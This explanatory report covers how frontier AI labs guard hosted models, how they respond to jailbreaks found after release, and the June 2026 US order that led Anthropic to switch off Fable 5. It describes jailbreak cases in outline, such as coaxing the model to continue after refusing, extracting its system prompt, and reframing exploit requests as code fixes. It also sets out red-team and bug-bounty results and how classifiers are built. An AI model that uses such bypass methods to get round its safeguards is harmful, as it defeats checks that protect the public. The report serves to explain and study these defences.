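# How frontier AI labs respond to jailbreaks after release and to government orders to withdraw models

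## How a hosted AI model is released, guarded and switched off

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They fit their models with safeguards against misuse, for example in cyberattacks, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce output the safeguards should have blocked. When someone finds a jailbreak in a model already on sale, the company has to judge how serious it is and decide how to respond, and sometimes a government intervenes too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of a reported jailbreak and placed export controls on two of the company's models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Anthropic switched both off for all users. Claude Fable 5, the one on general sale, became available again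 on 1 July.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. Customers type into an app or connect their own software through an interface called an API, and every request goes to those servers. The provider can therefore quickly change the safeguards or stop answering altogether. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said publicly in November 2026 that its Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A commercial model has more points of access to shut off, since cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft may also sell access to it.

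The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file itself, as Meta did with Llama 3. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot recall it once people have copied it, and an order to withdraw it would leave those copies running. Most of the safeguards stay behind too. Account checks, filters and logs belong to the provider's servers, and a person running a private copy can simply leave them out. The model's own training to refuse does travel with the file, but further training on harmful examples can undo it, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include the four labs named above.)

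The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats misuse of hosted models as a relatively low-stakes problem, partly because they "can be undeployed if clearly misused", and partly because small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse does. That seems reasonable for fraud or spam, but the argument is weaker where one successful attack could do great damage, and in every case it depends on the provider noticing the misuse.

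### The path of one request

Providers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and procedures for detecting and patching jailbreaks. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI has described a similar mix.

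A programmer might paste in the code for a login page and ask a hosted model to find its security flaws. This request is hard to handle because it is dual-use. The page's owner needs the answer to fix the flaws, but an attacker could use the same answer to break in.

Access limits apply first. The provider knows which account sent the request and what that account may do. Some companies keep their strongest models, or versions with looser safeguards, for customers they have vetted. Through Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive cybersecurity. Vetting is hard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can fabricate credentials and change employers, and that small organisations with good purposes may lack the staff to satisfy strict checks.

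The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs during use and blocks those it judges dangerous. A company can make one by instructing an ordinary language model to judge each request, which is simple to set up but slow and expensive at high volume. A specially trained classifier takes longer to build but costs less to run. A linear probe, which checks the main model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, is cheaper still, though it usually needs retraining for each new version of the model. None of these can detect the programmer's intentions, although who is asking, and about whose system, often matters more than the wording of the request.

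If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse some or all of it because of its training. Developers show a model examples of good answers and refusals, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses that human or AI judges prefer. A well-trained model might explain the flaw in the login page and how to fix it but decline to write a working attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Jailbreaks are possible because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model and the right prompt can draw it out.

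As the model writes, a second classifier may score the answer piece by piece, so that it can cut the text off midway without making the user wait for a full check. The exchange can then go to slower review. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and human reviewers would handle the hard cases. Review over time can catch patterns that no single request reveals, such as an account sending many questions within an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques. It can also mistake a security researcher for an attacker, and it raises privacy questions. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring the company's own training and testing at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

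### Kinds of jailbreak, and the cost of caution

Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a film ends. If a customer finds a way of asking that gets it to reveal the ending of one thriller and nothing else, that is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour. If the same technique worked for every film on the programme, it would be a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviours.

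Now suppose another customer asks what time the late showing ends, and the chatbot refuses. This mistaken blocking of a harmless request is called a false positive. The cinema might deliberately accept some false positives so that fewer spoilers get out. For example, it could have the chatbot refuse nearly every question about a film's last half hour, even though most of those questions are innocent. Anthropic uses the term safety margin for the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose, and it set an unusually wide margin for Fable 5.

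Before opening night, the cinema could also ask a few people to try to extract the endings. Red-teaming means testing a model by attacking its safeguards with the developer's knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using testers who know both the subject and the methods of attack, and having them test the system in the form that customers will use.

Capability gain, or uplift, matters in nearly every dispute about jailbreaks. It is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak can work and still provide almost no uplift, for example if the information it extracts is already widely published. Two people can therefore agree that a safeguard failed but disagree about whether the failure matters.

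Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects its own products to have many minor jailbreaks and some narrow but harmful ones. If that is right, no model could be released under a rule that prohibited all jailbreaks, so a company needs another standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to sell.

### Safety frameworks as release rules

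The labs set that standard in what the industry calls frontier AI safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic with the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. In these frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it.

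A company could instead use the amount of computing used in training as a trigger, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or a direct estimate of risk, which would be most relevant but is very hard to produce reliably. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies have chosen capability thresholds for cyber risk as a workable compromise, and these thresholds mostly concern whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could conduct a whole attack without human help.

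The companies' thresholds differ considerably. Amazon's concerns help for a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive hacking. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and a model can reach Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. The same model could presumably exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Several of the definitions also depend on words such as "significant" or "material", which leave the developer to decide how much help is too much.

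Testing reduces that discretion but doesn't remove it. Companies often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, then with the safeguards in place, and again close to release. They give the model hacking puzzles with known solutions, have it attack simulated networks, or compare how people perform with and without its help. Each method has a weakness. For example, the puzzle solutions may have been in the training data, and the simulated networks may have nobody defending them. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of tests would.

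OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties a model's release to risk thresholds. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical threshold, the commitment also covers development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides whether to accept the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Because of that evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. Officials told reporters the same day that the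 model needed additional safety measures before launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026).

Other frameworks share this outline. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical capability levels the company has set. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready, and schedules for testing that can continue after release.

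Companies still write most of these rules for themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks, which gives parts of them legal weight.

A jailbreak found after release does not fit neatly into this scheme. It undermines the company's claim that its safeguards are good enough for a model this capable, but it does not show that the model has become more capable, so it need not cross any threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep checking safeguards after release, because attackers learn. But its report expressly excludes jailbreak prevention from its scope, and it offers no agreed point at which a company should withdraw a model because a safeguard has failed.

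### What a company can do after release

A provider of a hosted model has a range of responses, and they differ most in how many innocent users bear the cost.

| Response | What the company does | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a classifier | Retrains it to recognise the new technique | More false positives on similar but harmless requests |
| Ban accounts | Cuts off the people it believes are misusing the model | Little for most; a legitimate researcher may lose access by mistake |
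| Restrict features or access | Turns off a tool, or keeps it for vetted customers | Ordinary users lose the tool; small organisations may fail the vetting |
| Send requests to a weaker model | Has a less capable model answer the requests it blocks | Poorer answers, sometimes to harmless questions |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version back in service | Everyone loses the improvements, and software built on the newer version may stop working properly |
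| Withdraw | Ends access to the model for some or all users | Those users lose every use of it, including the harmless ones |

Companies can combine these measures. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 report by adding a new classifier and sending the requests it blocked to an older model, Opus 4.8. Routine coding was interrupted more often as a result. A new classifier takes time to train and test, so as a stopgap, Anthropic's 2024 plan includes strengthening the safety instructions sent to the model with each request.

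The less disruptive measures are also easier to get around. A banned user may open another account, and a patch aimed at one technique may miss the next. Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further jailbreaks because the model no longer responds to anyone. But it cuts off legitimate users along with criminals, including a hospital's programmer and defenders who were using the model to find flaws in their own systems.

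### Choice, request and order

A withdrawn model looks the same to users whether the company or a government decided to remove it. The two cases differ in who can restore the model and in what happens if the company refuses to withdraw it.

Sometimes the company itself makes the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers had never had access to the model, so this was not a withdrawal, which ends access to a model already released. A company that delays or withdraws a model by choice needs no rule to do so, and can reverse its decision whenever it is satisfied. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its policy to make clear that it may pause development even where the policy does not require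 it.

A government may also ask a company to limit a model's release without ordering it to. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A request carries no legal penalty of its own, so the company is formally free to refuse, but it may feel less free to do so because the same government can issue orders.

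Under a binding order, the company must comply or risk a penalty, and it can restore access only when the government lifts or relaxes the order, or a court sets it aside. A company may also withdraw more than the order requires. The directive that Anthropic received on 12 June barred access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that day. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned them off for everyone.

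## The release of Claude Fable 5 and the first disputed jailbreak

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to sell it to the public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It let only a limited set of partners use the model, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class eventually. According to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, it planned to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs and try them first on a model from its less capable Opus line, where a failure would matter less.

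In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release needed highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it launched Claude Fable 5 and called the new safeguards robust enough for general use. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

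The launch announcement credited a few months of work and did not mention the previous week's statement, but the two may be compatible. On 2 June Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, but it had also chosen to use imprecise safeguards that blocked many harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. If that is what changed, Anthropic had postponed making the safeguards precise.

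### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5 from 9 June. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the defenders and infrastructure companies already in Project Glasswing, and planned to add more in consultation with the US government. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (the fragments it writes), less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

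Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the launch document describing the model's tests and risks, gives an idea of how much the safeguards had to block. With the safeguards off, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control. The model produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most capable model below the Mythos class. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these rates would be lower against a real user's machine.

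The gap was much smaller when the task was to reproduce known flaws from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of these tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. Mythos 5's advantage was therefore mostly in exploiting flaws rather than finding them, which helps explain what Anthropic later chose to allow.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of the model, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside, but cautioned that nobody was actively defending the simulated networks.

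Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk. The company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, which covers models that give meaningful technical help but still depend on people to complete large operations. It added the new safeguards anyway because the test results were so strong. Anthropic relied largely on its own judgement, rather than mechanically applying a threshold, both when it withheld Mythos Preview and when it decided to sell Fable 5.

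### What the classifiers block

Fable 5's cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe screens every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on examples of forbidden exchanges and simulated jailbreaks. It gave extra weight to long tasks that Fable 5 carries out by itself, because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers.

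After the model went back on sale in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers are meant to sort requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit it to people it trusts |
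| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The two dual-use categories are the difficult ones because the classifiers cannot detect a user's intentions, so Anthropic blocks the high-risk work for both professional testers and criminals.

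Finding software flaws can be either high risk or low risk. Anthropic wants to allow it when other widely available models could find the same flaw, because defenders need to fix it, and to block it when only Fable 5 could. The same request can therefore move from high risk to low risk as competitors improve. A classifier would also probably struggle to tell the two cases apart reliably, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

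The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's unusually wide margin would frustrate users, but accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the boundary will probably reach something harmless. An attacker has to get much further to reach an exploit.

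When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstated Opus 4.8's limits when it reported that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, given how well Opus 4.8 did at reproducing known flaws. Anthropic claimed only that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which people could already buy.

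At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists probably encountered them far more often than people doing work such as drafting contracts, because Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer reported hardly ever triggering the classifiers, but that is one user's experience. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later listed the safeguards, price and data retention among the subjects of customer feedback that the company was addressing.

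The angriest complaints were about a hidden safeguard. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, including an estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Within two days Anthropic changed the safeguard so that these requests went openly to an Opus model, like those caught by the other safeguards. Very few people were affected, but a hidden limit is worse than a visible one in at least one respect, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot know that a better one was available.

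### Testing before launch

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that Anthropic could catch the attacker before the jailbreak came into wide use. Most of the testers worked from a set of realistic attack tasks that earlier Opus models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

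| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then several steps of some longer attacks; no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
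| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak; about five seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No hours given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
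| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |

The launch announcement highlighted the bug bounty, a competition run with the security company Gray Swan that paid people for finding jailbreaks. It had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, and nearly all were on Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Contestants also could not automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Anthropic disclosed these limits in the system card.

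The UK institute's work seems more informative, because it tested the safeguards that customers would face. Its staff needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They took about two more days to extend the method to longer attacks, where it worked only some of the time. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against treating the time spent as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

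Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is compatible with the institute's result if the classifiers recognised published techniques but remained vulnerable to new ones. An expert with a few days could apparently make progress, roughly as Anthropic had said it expected.

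The classifiers caught almost everything when nobody tried to evade them. On one exploit-writing test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But they did so only after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do a lot of work before it was blocked.

The system card names no US government tester in its account of these attacks. The government was involved in other ways, including in the plans for Mythos 5. After the June order, Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had examined both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say how many hours the researchers spent or give their detailed findings.

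### The launch-week claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user well known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots in support. Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

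Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with tasks such as developing bioweapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a familiar weakness of nearly all large language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so persuading it to continue does not disable them.

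The company also disputed the examples, concluding that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

Anthropic was well placed to check because it could examine its own traffic, but it was also judging its own product. SecurityWeek cited no independent examination of the screenshots. The point about outputs from another model is plausible, since Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier blocks a request. The system prompt matters least, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

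### Whether output inside the safety margin counts

By the spokesperson's definition, a jailbreak had to get past the core safeguards and give the attacker real help. The usual definition requires only output that the safeguards should have blocked, and it covers safeguards other than classifiers. Anthropic counts the model's training to refuse among its layers of protection, so under the usual definition a person who talks Fable 5 out of a refusal that its developers intended has jailbroken it, even if the answer is in any public library. By that standard Pliny may well have succeeded, at least with the outputs that really came from Fable 5, but the success was small.

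The safety margin is a harder case. Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to find a common kind of flaw that many cheaper tools can also find. The classifier blocks the request because it resembles a more harmful one, the programmer rephrases it, and the model answers. Anthropic would have allowed the answer if it had a more precise classifier, so one could argue that no safeguard failed in a way that matters. However, the company did set the classifier to block the request, and the programmer got around it, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak.

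By the end of June, Anthropic was using the word in this broader way. It attributed output inside the safety margin to a "minor jailbreak" and said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, including the one from Amazon that preceded the order of 12 June. This usage also differed from the launch announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) had used "minor" in a footnote for jailbreaks that work only in very limited contexts or need extra effort to adapt to each new situation. A jailbreak that is minor in that earlier sense can still be harmful. Trajectory Labs' method, for example, did not carry over to every task but produced a browser exploit.

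The broader definition seems more useful. Under the spokesperson's definition, "this was not a jailbreak" could mean that the safeguards held or that they failed harmlessly, and an outsider could not tell which. But a company that uses the broader definition must admit to many jailbreaks, and customers or officials who hear the word may assume the worst. Anthropic later tried to address this by proposing severity scores that put jailbreaks with no capability gain at the bottom of the scale.

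### Later changes to the safeguards

Apart from its June patch, Anthropic's main changes to Fable's safeguards have let more harmless requests through, starting with biology. At launch the company blocked almost every biology question, partly because of results like those from an exercise in the system card. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist did better than all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. The sample was very small, but Anthropic also concluded from its wider testing that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons.

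Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts on them, and retrained it on new examples. In its tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic defended releasing Fable 5 with the broader classifier, saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

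Opus 5, released in July, had the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1, which went on sale on 1 September according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, was also allowed to find software flaws, but it could not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing and for scanning compiled programs without source code also continued to go to Opus models.

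Anthropic estimated that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Some of the drop came from the decision to permit vulnerability finding, which would reduce blocks even if the classifier became no better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic said it was still using a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyber tasks. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

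Anthropic has continued to release one model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes a single model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the only difference was Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, which gives some professionals blocked by Fable's classifiers a way to use the model for their work.

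## The order of 12 June 2026 and the return of Fable 5

Pliny's claim led only to a public argument, but a second report from launch week led to Anthropic switching off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, and both models were off by Friday night.

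### What the Amazon researchers found

The researchers tested Fable 5 on code that contained known security flaws. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reported that the model refused to review the code for security problems but ended up writing patches for it. To patch a flaw, the model first has to find it, so an attacker could use the same output to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

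Anthropic did not mention the exploit code at first. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The exploit makes the finding look somewhat worse, because Anthropic's own categories put exploit writing among the high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. How much worse depends on how hard the exploit was to write, which Anthropic later tested.

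Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted her as calling the official response "way out of line" with what the researchers had written. She thought the researchers had got Fable 5 to repair bugs and help confirm that the repairs worked, which is what defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic chose her, so she was not a neutral reviewer, but she has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and published her reasoning.

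### From Amazon to the Treasury

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and told him he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

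Axios' sources gave a slightly different account. They said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning. It is also unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

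Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic had announced 150 new members of Project Glasswing. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, traced the later conflict partly to that expansion. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of the Post's account, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told it there were about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

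According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this company a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked the company's access without needing a threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

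Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied in July that Jassy's call was the basis for the order, telling a House committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The timing still suggests that the call mattered, because the letter went out the day after the call and three days after the launch, which Anthropic says the government had known about in advance.

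### The Friday calls and the 90-minute deadline

Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5, an official told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, and his colleagues added that it was simple, worked on other models too, and revealed no defect in Fable 5's safety systems. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, listed Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials on the calls. The officials were unmoved because they thought Amazon's findings had already proved the danger.

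A person on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller reportedly cited a national security threat but gave no details. Nolan also reported the 90-minute deadline, citing a source familiar with Anthropic. Some later articles present the deadline as fact, but all of these accounts seem to depend on Anthropic's side, and none of the officials quoted in them confirms or denies it.

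It is still plausible. If the caller did set that deadline, it expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Nolan's source also said that Anthropic had received no earlier warning of a national security threat, which seems to conflict with the hours of talks that officials described. Both statements could be true if the morning calls were about a jailbreak and it was first presented as a matter of national security in the 1 pm call.

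### The letter and the shutdown

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Lutnick told Amodei in it that the company now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, or to make either model available to any foreign national. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

Reuters, which saw a copy of the order, reported that Lutnick's reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could have named the users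 he feared without describing the flaw they might use.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French engineer in Chicago might even share a company account with an American colleague. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer.

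The shutdown took a few hours. Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm, with an error message recommending Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic's other models kept working.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, and that it used export controls knowing Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. On the Friday calls, officials asked Anthropic to pull the model, with no exception for Americans, which supports the first claim. The second is harder to establish because nothing officials said in public confirms that they knew Anthropic did not check users' nationality, though they may have.

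### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's science advisory council, published the fullest version of the administration's case on 13 June. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he declined. Sacks expected the administration to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

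Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. His account was partly second-hand, and he introduced it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. But other sources on the administration's side were just as critical. One told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

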